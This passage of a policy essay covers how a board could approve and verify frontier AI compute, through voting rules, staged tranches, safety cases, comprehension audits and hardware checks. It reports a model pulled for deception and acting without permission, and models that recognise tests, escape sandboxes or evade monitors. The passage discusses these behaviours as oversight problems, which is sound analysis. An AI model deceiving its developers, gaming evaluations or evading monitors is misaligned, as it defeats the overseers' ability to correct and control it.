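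Members can also influence one another. The nuclear commissioners vote in writing, but the system e-mails each vote to the other commissioners' offices, so later voters can see how their colleagues voted. An AI board could collect a sealed first vote from every member, then discuss the case and hold a final vote. This would preserve some independence and keep the benefits of discussion.

### When the board does not decide in time

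A board may miss its deadline, split evenly or lose its quorum. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a request generally fails if the vote is 2–2 or there is no quorum. Under the commission's *Resolution of 2-2 Vote* (2011), a reactor does not get its full-power operating licence if the vote is tied, but an application to export nuclear material or equipment goes to the president. The commission can also put off some decisions until it has a fifth member.

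Refusing a licence on a tie is cautious, but the same rule blocks new safety measures. *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, describes two tied votes within two weeks that defeated staff proposals on security at nuclear plants. One proposal would have given the public more information about security inspections, and the other would have required plants to prepare for a more realistic threat.

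A tie can leave people unsure what the board has decided. In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) split 2–2 on whether to uphold an internal ruling against the government's attempt to abandon a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Northey (2011), in *Confusion reigns in wake of deadlocked NRC's Yucca vote*, reports that the tie effectively froze the project and that lawmakers and regulators disagreed about its fate.

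An AI board could avoid both problems by basing its default on what happens to the project rather than to the motion. A new project would get no compute without approval, while a tied vote would be enough to pause a run or tighten its conditions. Since half the members could then stop a run, the board would need to reconsider each pause within days.

The opposite default is approval unless the board objects in time. US merger law works roughly this way. Companies may usually complete a deal after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or go to court. This rule protects applicants from a slow board, but it also makes the board easy to disable by leaving its seats empty. If the board's silence means refusal, empty seats stop every project, which gives companies a strong reason to press for new appointments but also a reason to press for the board's abolition. For large training runs,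 refusal still seems the better default.

Deadlines make this default easier for companies to accept. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2016 procedures, commissioners normally had 10 business days to vote on a staff paper, and the commission aimed to finish most papers within 18. Commissioners had 60 business days for a final rule. In August 2026 the commission adopted a temporary timetable for 17 final rules it was rewriting under a presidential order. Its *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026) gives commissioners 10 or 15 business days for each rule and cuts the usual extension from five days to two. A board under the same pressure would still meet its deadlines, but its members might read less of each application.

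A ten-business-day review is a small delay before a 90-day training run. The delay matters more if the board has to review the run again partway through because of a worrying test result. If the company in the earlier example kept training during those two weeks, it would use about another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rules need to state whether training must pause during a review. For a hardware purchase, the company can sign a contract that takes effect only if the board approves. The supplier would probably charge for keeping the offer open, which gives the board a reason to decide on time.

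### Appeals

Allowing refused applicants a second hearing makes a voting rule less strict. Suppose an appeal goes to a fresh panel of five with the same accuracy, again deciding by simple majority. The share of safe projects that eventually pass rises from 94% to 99.7%, but the share of unsafe projects that pass nearly doubles, from 5.8% to 11%. Resubmitting an unchanged application has the same effect.

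A board can limit appeals by hearing them only if the applicant has new evidence or can show a factual error, a conflict of interest or a breach of procedure. An applicant that had changed its project could apply again, because the board would be judging a different project.

Appeals usually correct only wrong refusals, because companies challenge those but nobody applies for a review of a wrong approval. The board's own staff, a dissenting member or an outside evaluator should therefore be able to request a review of an approval. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a request for reconsideration fails if the vote is tied. For an AI project already under way, it would be safer to suspend the approval on a tie.

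Decisions by a company's ethics board might be open to appeal to the directors. Schuett and colleagues mention a contract that lets directors override the board if they reach the same voting majority. This leaves the final decision with people who have a duty to shareholders, but at least they have to make it openly and under their own names.

Research on shared resources favours quick, cheap procedures. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom to pooled computing power. Ostrom found that long-lasting institutions for managing fisheries, forests and irrigation tend to give users cheap ways to settle disputes, a say in the rules, and monitors who answer to them. These features suit a committee dividing a supercomputer among scientists, but they are less suitable for safety review, because most of the people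 an AI system might harm don't use the cluster, and monitors who answered only to users might neglect everyone else.

### Published reasons and signs of a rubber stamp

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes many of its decisions along with each commissioner's vote, and a member who disagrees can add separate views. Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 12 No. 16* describes a case in which the commissioners rejected the staff's draft rule on accounting for nuclear material, told the staff to stop work on it, and posted their votes with explanations.

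An AI board could publish the vote, the reasons, any conditions and the approximate amount of compute. It would have to keep security details and model designs private, but it would not always have to keep amounts secret. INCITE publishes the names of its winners and the number of node-hours each received. A company would probably object if the board published its hardware request before it had signed the contract, because suppliers could raise their prices. The board might release those decisions after the contract is signed.

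Such a record helps outsiders recognise a board that approves whatever it receives, but the approval rate alone is a poor guide. If one project in ten is unsafe, the five independent members in the earlier example would approve about 85% of all projects by simple majority. They would have roughly a 4% chance of approving 20 in a row, so a run that long would be suspicious. But a board that saw five frontier projects a year would need four years to reach 20, and companies may drop their worst plans before applying, leaving a good board with little to refuse. A high refusal rate does not prove that a board is strict about safety either, since INCITE turned down almost half of its applicants for 2026 for lack of computing time.

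Frequent unanimous votes can be an early sign that board members aren't judging independently. Five independent members who are each right 80% of the time would all agree in about a third of cases, and the chance of five unanimous votes in a row would be about 0.4%. Real boards agree more often because some cases are easy and members talk to one another, so the sealed first votes are a better test. If those are also nearly always unanimous, the members are probably relying on the same source or responding to the same pressure.

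Approval dates are harder to explain away. If approvals regularly come after the company has signed the lease or started the run, the board isn't controlling those decisions. Other useful signs are how often the board departs from its staff's advice, how often it asks for evidence the company did not offer, and whether its conditions have ever changed a project. A condition that only repeats what the company had already planned should not count. Another sign is what the board did after an approved project went wrong. A serious board would normally reopen the approval and publish what it had missed.

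## What a project must show, and releasing compute in stages

A board that reads only what a company chooses to send will mostly see arguments for approval. The board can avoid this by publishing a list of what an application must contain and releasing no compute until it has everything on the list. Suppose a company asks for 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the old US reporting threshold, for a run on 200,000 chips of the type in the earlier examples.

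| Part of the application | What the company would submit | How the board could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and purpose | 10²⁷ FLOP over about 145 days, for a general-purpose model | Logs of chip use |
| Forecast | Expected training loss and test scores at each checkpoint, with ranges | Results of smaller runs |
| Tests of the previous model | All results on hacking, biology and deception, including bad ones | Repeating a sample of the tests |
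| Security | Who can reach the weights, and what the model can reach | Attacks by outside testers |
| Safety case | The argument that the next stage is acceptably safe | A written rebuttal from someone outside the team |
| Stopping conditions | Events that halt the run without a meeting | Drills |

The Training Authorization Application described earlier does not include stopping conditions or the previous model's test results. Those results are the only direct test evidence available before training starts, but a new model can be worse than the last one. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in an interview that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead on tasks without asking permission (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

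METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes existing company commitments to halt development if safeguards are insufficient, but managers then have to decide what "insufficient" means. A board could ask for stopping conditions that require less judgement, such as a loss outside the forecast range, a connection to an outside network or an alarm that nobody answers. Once the decision is made, stopping can be very quick. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's "Control Room" system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

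### Forecasting a run from smaller ones

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%, since *e*⁻⁰·⁷ ≈ 0.5. Under the scaling laws, loss falls with training compute *C* roughly as

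*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵅ.

*E* is a floor on the loss, set by the unpredictability of the text. Developers train several small models, choose the *E*, *A* and α that best fit the results, and extend the curve to the size they want. In an invented example with a floor of 0.5, runs of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP reach losses of 0.900, 0.840 and 0.789. The part above the floor shrinks by 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, so the forecast for 10²⁷ FLOP is 0.746.

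Predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do is much harder. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's own figures. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

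Loss can be a poor guide to dangerous skills because it is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may depend on a tiny part of it. Many dangerous tasks also have a long series of steps, so a small, steady improvement in each step can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 61%.

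Loss also leaves out what developers add after pre-training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, so a board that relied on loss would have missed most of it.

Pachocki still wants developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. Microsoft's AI chief replied that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, because the test text is OpenAI's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας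 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. A board could solve some of these problems by keeping its own secret test text and measuring loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

For a single run, the loss forecast is most useful as an alarm. If the loss falls well below the forecast, the company has either a better method than it told the board about or a problem with its measurements. The board should still ask for separate forecasts of dangerous abilities, with wide ranges, and record how accurate each company's forecasts turn out to be.

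### How a safety case is built

Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. Each one covers deployment in a particular context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. Context matters for both. For example, an argument that a model is safe to train on a cluster with no internet connection does not show that engineers can safely give it access to their e-mail.

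The writer starts with one narrow claim, for example that the next month of reinforcement learning on this cluster will not cause serious harm. The writer then sets out smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the smaller claims usually concern whether the model would try to do harm, whether it could get out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs), and whether people would notice in time to stop it.

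OpenAI is now having outsiders test some claims of this kind. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and that the assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer. The last two columns below illustrate what such a case might rely on and how it might go wrong.

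| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks and the scores they gave | Reviewers overlook a task that rewards cheating |
| Demanding tests do not bring it out | Attempts by testers to provoke it | The model recognises the tests |
| No model has tried it during internal use | Alerts from the monitoring system | The monitors missed it |
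| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Trials of the monitors on known bad behaviour | The model plans without writing its reasoning down |

The third claim depends on the fourth. If the monitors cannot detect a model's plans, months without an alert prove very little. A board should look for such links, because a case with four supporting claims can depend mostly on one.

Layered safeguards need similar care, because their failure rates can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent. If a model can escape its sandbox in 1% of attempts and the monitors have a 10% miss rate, a company might claim that the risk of an undetected escape is 0.1%. The risk could be higher, because a model clever enough to escape may also be better than average at hiding from the monitors.

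### Models that recognise a test

Evidence from testing is probably the weakest part of a safety case for a very capable model. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, evaluators can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behaviour in similar situations is below about 3/*n*. A thousand such tests would put that limit at about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 950 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 50 are informative, and the limit rises to about 6%.

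In practice the board would not know that the number was 950. Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which the results block further work. OpenAI also wants to keep automatic graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training, which would avoid the mistake Anthropic made in some of its runs.

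Pachocki expects the next generation of models to be more aware of tests and training, and today's methods of checking alignment to work less well. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, therefore proposes that the first shared limit on capability should depend on how well people can monitor the models. This condition is sensible because a board that can't see what a model is doing has little reason to trust the rest of the safety case.

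A board could rely less on tests by asking for evidence from ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. It could also give more weight to containment, which does not depend on the model's intentions.

### OpenAI's rule for reinforcement learning

On 28 September 2026, during its autumn training pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

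卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team writes its case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report". The team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company begins pausing every run that relies on it. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

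The dissent report seems the most valuable part for a review board to copy. Board members have limited time, and a colleague who knows the systems can find a weak argument much faster than they can. The rule is strict on paper because each reviewer has a veto, but the named reviewers are all managers of the company that wants the model. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it, but the procedure does not require their consent.

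The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them and still finish pre-training before anyone wrote a safety case. This is partly reasonable, because models usually begin to act on computer systems during reinforcement learning, but a finished base model is already worth stealing. The guidelines also do not cover the purchase of the chips.

OpenAI was still introducing the procedure in September. By 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). In September, thezvi doubted the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

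### Releasing 10²⁷ FLOP in three tranches

A board does not have to decide on the whole request at once. It can release part of the compute, look at the results and then decide on the rest. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, 200,000 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so the full run takes

10²⁷ / (8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

The table divides the run into tranches of 10%, 30% and 60%. It uses an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour and the invented loss curve from earlier.

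| Tranche | FLOP | Days of training | Ends on day | Cost of chip time | Forecast loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁶ | 14.5 | 14.5 | $139 million | 0.789 |
| 30% | 3 × 10²⁶ | 43.4 | 58 | $417 million | 0.762 |
| 60% | 6 × 10²⁶ | 86.8 | 145 | $833 million | 0.746 |

The first review comes after about two weeks. By then the board can check whether the loss is following the forecast, whether the cluster is as secure in operation as it was designed to be, and whether the company's logs match its plan. It can also test the model's abilities. Early results tend to understate what a finished model of the same size could do, because developers usually adjust the training near the end to lower the loss. A company can correct for this by making that adjustment on a separate copy of the checkpoint, which takes little extra compute.

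By day 58 the model has had 40% of the compute but has made over 60% of the improvement in loss that remained after the first tranche, so tests at this point are much better evidence about the final model than those at the first review. The board would still be approving a 2.5-fold increase in compute, after a fourfold increase at the first review. A board that wanted a review at every doubling, the interval OpenAI's policy once used, would need further reviews at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

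The kind of training on each side of a boundary may matter more than the percentages. If the company plans to finish pre-training at 40% and spend the rest on reinforcement learning, the second review comes just before the model starts to practise tasks. The board can then examine those tasks, and Anthropic's experiment with flawed environments suggests that it should. If pre-training ends at 55% instead, the board should move the review there, or it will approve months of reinforcement learning before the company has settled on the tasks.

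Companies can also learn from a separate, smaller run, as OpenAI did in August 2026 before its largest reinforcement learning run. In the example, a pilot with 1% of the compute would take about a day and a half on the full cluster and cost $14 million. Unlike an early checkpoint, a pilot model can go through every stage of training, so developers can find problems in the later stages early. A pilot will not reveal abilities that appear only at larger scale.

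Instead of controlling the run, a board with budget authority could release hardware in stages, starting with 20,000 chips. The remaining chips would not stand idle during a review, because the company would not have them yet. But 20,000 chips would need the full 145 days to do the first 10% of the work, so the project would take far longer.

### The cost of waiting

If all 200,000 chips stand idle for a week, the cost at $2 per chip-hour is

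200,000 × 168 hours × $2 ≈ $67 million.

That is about 5% of the $1.4 billion cost of chip time for the whole run. A board that took ten business days over each of its two reviews would cost the company about $269 million. An 11-day halt, as long as OpenAI's in September, would cost $106 million on this cluster.

The company normally pays for the wait. If it owns the chips, they lose value while idle, and if it rents them, it keeps paying the cloud provider. In a publicly funded project, taxpayers would pay. The real cost is lower if the chips can be used for other work, but a company can't always find a week's work for a large cluster at short notice. Waiting may also let a rival release its model first, which the chip price doesn't account for. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

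These costs put pressure on the people who review a run. Everyone in the company can see that each day of delay costs $9.6 million, but nobody can put a similar figure on the danger that the delay might prevent. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes this kind of pressure. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously.

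Roughly, if an accident would do $100 billion of damage, a week's wait pays for itself by reducing the chance of the accident by about 1 in 1,500. The board would still have to judge whether another week of tests would achieve that, but it would at least be comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of an accident.

The pressure also grows as the run goes on, because by the second review the company has already used $556 million of chip time and will not want to waste it. But that money is spent whatever the board decides, and the company may still be able to use the work if the board refuses. OpenAI, for example, hopes to use the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning.

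Boards can reduce the cost of waiting by setting review dates at the start, so that the company can line up other work for the chips and budget for the delay. Two one-week reviews would add about 10% to the cost of chip time. The board can also start testing before a tranche ends. If it tests a checkpoint from day 7, it can decide on day 14 without stopping the run, but by then the model will have had twice as much compute as the version the board tested. This gap seems acceptable for the first review, but not for a model that has already shown dangerous abilities.

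### Whether anyone understands the work

An application may describe code, training tasks and experiments that AI systems produced and no person has read closely. A board would usually question the team, but the team may know little more about the work than the board does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it, and that work stop if nobody can.

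As part of their evidence that this is necessary, Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and did not work much faster on average.

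This is good evidence that human review is becoming less thorough, but how much understanding the companies have lost is less clear. Reviewers can understand code without commenting on it, and open-source projects may not resemble those inside a frontier company. Shen and Tamkin studied people learning an unfamiliar tool, whereas training teams are mostly specialists.

An audit covers one "contribution", such as a new dataset, a change to the training method or a finished experiment. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but they must answer questions themselves. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody can explain each important part.

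The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team must stop developing that contribution, and the company cannot release any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures bring heavier penalties, including the withdrawal of earlier releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. To encourage honesty, the results should not affect anyone's performance review.

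Auditors could examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest number for three months. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore show that a company has broadly lost track of its work, but they could easily miss the one badly understood change that makes a model dangerous. Auditors would need to choose some cases by risk, starting with changes to the training tasks and the monitoring system.

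A compute board could require a round of audits before releasing each tranche of compute, and withhold the next tranche after a serious failure. It could also audit the safety case by asking the people who wrote it to defend it without help from an AI system. The auditors would need months inside the company to learn its systems, so the embedded assessors now starting work at OpenAI would be better placed than board members to carry out these audits.

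Bodkin and colleagues give evidence of the decline in human review, but none on the effect of the audits. A trial would have to show that different auditors give the same team the same grade, that teams cannot pass by rehearsing, and that failed audits predict real faults. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make researchers check AI's work more carefully, citing an older experiment in which people who felt accountable relied less blindly on automation. This may not hold for teams that direct hundreds of AI agents at once.

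To pass an audit, a team must understand the design of its work, how the software behaves and how it reached its results. It does not have to explain the trained model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, because nobody could pass such a test today. This limits the safety value of the audits, since a team could pass every one without knowing why its model deceives people.

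## Checking that compute is used as approved

After approving a project, a board has to check whether the company keeps to the terms. Suppose the board has released the first tranche of the 10²⁷ FLOP run, which is 10²⁶ FLOP on 200,000 chips. If the board controls training runs, it needs to know whether the company trained the model it described and stopped at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the board controls the hardware budget, it needs to know whether the company has 200,000 chips rather than 250,000, which is easier to check.

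| Check | What the reviewer sees | What it exposes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company declaration | Figures the company reports | Little | In use |
| Audit of logs and accounts | Jobs, chip-hours, contracts | Research plans, prices | In trial with outside reviewers |
| Cloud providers' reports and customer checks | Customers' identity and chip use | Who is building what, and how much | Partly in use |
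| Workload classification | Patterns of chip and network activity | The kind and timing of work | Tested in research |
| Power readings and satellite images | Electricity, heat, buildings | A site's size and position | In use to estimate size |
| Inspection | Chips, cables, records on site | Site layout, possibly trade secrets | In use for some exported chips |
| Location verification | Each chip's reply time | Where the chips are | Early use, in software |
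| Metering on the chip | A signed count of operations | How busy each chip is | Proposed |
| Limits on connected chips | Which chips work together | The design of the cluster | Proposed |

Several of these ratings draw on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which grades twenty mechanisms from deployable today to speculative. The grades are one researcher's judgement of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further ahead.

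### Declarations, logs and accounts

In a declaration, a company tells the board or regulator how much compute it plans to use and later how much it used. This commits the company to a figure, and it can face legal penalties if the figure is false, but the figure is not evidence of how much compute the company used. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures from developers and have no independent technical way to check them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

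Chip sales show how a declaration can mislead. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

An auditor can compare a declaration with the company's own records. The software that assigns jobs to chips logs how many chips each team used and for how long. The first tranche should take about 70 million chip-hours, which is 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. An auditor who knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% would estimate between 0.75 and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To narrow this range, the auditor can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data.

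Financial accounts matter more to a board with budget authority. Leases, invoices and delivery notes can reveal chips that do not appear in any job log. An auditor who finds payment for 250,000 chips and logs for 200,000 can ask about the other 50,000.

A company could edit its logs before the audit. To make this harder, it can send the auditor a hash of each day's log, a short code calculated from the whole file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the log since the hash was sent. The log could still have been false from the start. Protecting whistleblowers costs little and can help expose false logs, because engineers may know about a run that never appeared in the records.

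A more thorough audit would repeat part of the training. In a method called proof of learning, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used in between. The auditor picks a few of these intervals at random, retrains the model on the same data and checks that the resulting weights match. Ansari says this method needs more research, because current versions are not provably secure and none works at the scale of frontier training. Repeating 1% of the 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost about $14 million in chip time. The auditor would also need the weights and the data, which are the company's most valuable secrets.

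### Reports and customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers already collect billing data on how many chips each customer rents, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how such records could support an approval system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would check that notification before supplying the chips.

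Providers could also warn the authority as a customer approaches a threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a warning at the halfway point would come after about 35 million chip-hours on chips like those in the example.

A know-your-customer check establishes who owns and runs the customer and what it wants the compute for. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that relies on such checks to keep Chinese companies, among others, from using large amounts of American computing power in other countries. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries. A refusal to answer is a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers are also expected to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's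 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also counts linked data centres together.

The BIS rule's threshold equals the peak computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, these chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore gives suppliers a reason to learn who uses a data centre, but it does not reveal whether a customer has started a frontier training run. The Vanguard USA also reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

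Each provider sees only its own customers, so a regulator has to combine reports from several of them to see a developer's total use. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider, so the regulator would have to require the same records from the developer itself.

These reports create privacy risks even if nobody reads the data. A competitor can infer from a sudden rise in chip use that a new model is coming, and a central database of customers would be useful to an oppressive government. European privacy law also complicates transfers of customer information to the US.

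### Classifying workloads from usage data

Software can estimate what a cluster is doing from the activity of its chips, memory and network. Training usually keeps many chips busy at once and sends large amounts of data between them. According to Ansari, classifiers built from records such as those of MIT's Supercloud cluster have recognised AI training across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

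That figure could still mean many false alarms. Suppose the software correctly classifies 95% of training jobs and 95% of other jobs, and a general-purpose computing centre runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training. The software would flag 19 of the 20 training jobs and 49 of the 980 others, so about 72% of its alarms would be false. If 500 of the 1,000 jobs were training, only 5% of its alarms would be false.

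The 95% accuracy figure comes from cooperative settings, where nobody was trying to disguise a job. Ansari reports that no one has systematically tested accuracy against deliberate evasion. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because the model spends much of a training run producing answers, which can resemble serving customers.

Even with a perfect classifier, a board could not tell whether a training run was the one it had approved. The classifier could show that training continued after the first tranche should have ended, which would justify asking for the logs. This adds little for a company's own board, which can ask for the logs anyway. The classifier is more useful to a regulator, because a provider can run it without opening the customer's files, though the results would still reveal when the company was training.

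### What a power reading can show

A site with 200,000 chips would draw about 250 megawatts if it used as much power per chip as the Amazon cluster described earlier. The electricity company already meters a site of that size, and outsiders can often estimate its capacity from satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment. Infrared images can also reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre.

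Suppose a regulator has a reliable reading of 250 megawatts from a site.

| Claim | Does the reading settle it? |
|---|---|
| The site is large and most of its equipment is running | Yes |
| It contains about 200,000 AI chips | Only if the regulator knows the type of chip and that the site has little other equipment |
| Its chips have been switched off | The reading disproves this |
| It is training a model | No |
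| A training run there stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP | No |

A site's power use alone is not enough to tell whether it is training a model, serving millions of users or simulating the climate, because all three could draw the same 250 megawatts. How power use changes over time gives a hint, since large training runs keep it high for long periods, while demand from users tends to rise and fall during the day. But some scientific simulations also run steadily for weeks, and a company serving users can fill quiet hours with other work.

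Small runs are also hard to detect in a site's total power use. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than a thousandth of the power of the site in the example.

Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly identify other work as training, and thinks regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on the method. More is known about the accuracy of estimates of a site's size, though these don't show what the site's computers are being used for. With the margin of error that Epoch AI gives for its own figures, a site estimated at 250 megawatts would usually be between about 180 and 350.

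Better meters would not remove this limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that could be added to existing chips and would show signs of any tampering. These meters could measure each chip's energy use, but not what the chip was calculating.

Power readings expose few trade secrets, though a government may not want others to know the size and location of a military site. They work best for finding undeclared sites and testing claims that a whole site is idle. They could not have confirmed Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run, because the company never claimed to have switched its chips off.

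### Inspection

Inspectors can count chips, read their serial numbers, trace the cables between them and copy the logs without any new technology. If 4,000 of the 200,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked a random sample of 150 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of discovering it. If only 200 were missing, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. A sample cannot reveal extra chips in a building the inspectors do not know about, so they also need the purchase records.

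Nvidia already checks some exported chips at customers' sites, but a seller's count may not settle a dispute. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of the chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer. But the US and Singapore have been investigating for more than a year whether Megaspeed diverted chips, which it denies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

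The amount of notice inspectors give also matters. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill's March text lists only "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound. A board's approval could include a right to random visits at a few hours' notice.

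Visits take a lot of staff time and show only what is there on the day. Inspectors may also see the layout of a cluster or the security of the building. Ansari cites a proposed scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips. The scale's creators do not think anyone can carry out that level yet.

### Verifying a chip's location

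A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports or limits how people use it. The chip produces the evidence, so a reviewer could rely less on what the owner says. Location is the furthest advanced of the three main proposals, and works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
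3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
5. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance between the two.

If a server sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply *t* seconds later, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must therefore be within 750 kilometres of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area further.

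Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one does not prove that somebody has smuggled it. Regulators would need to follow up slow replies another way, such as by visiting the site.

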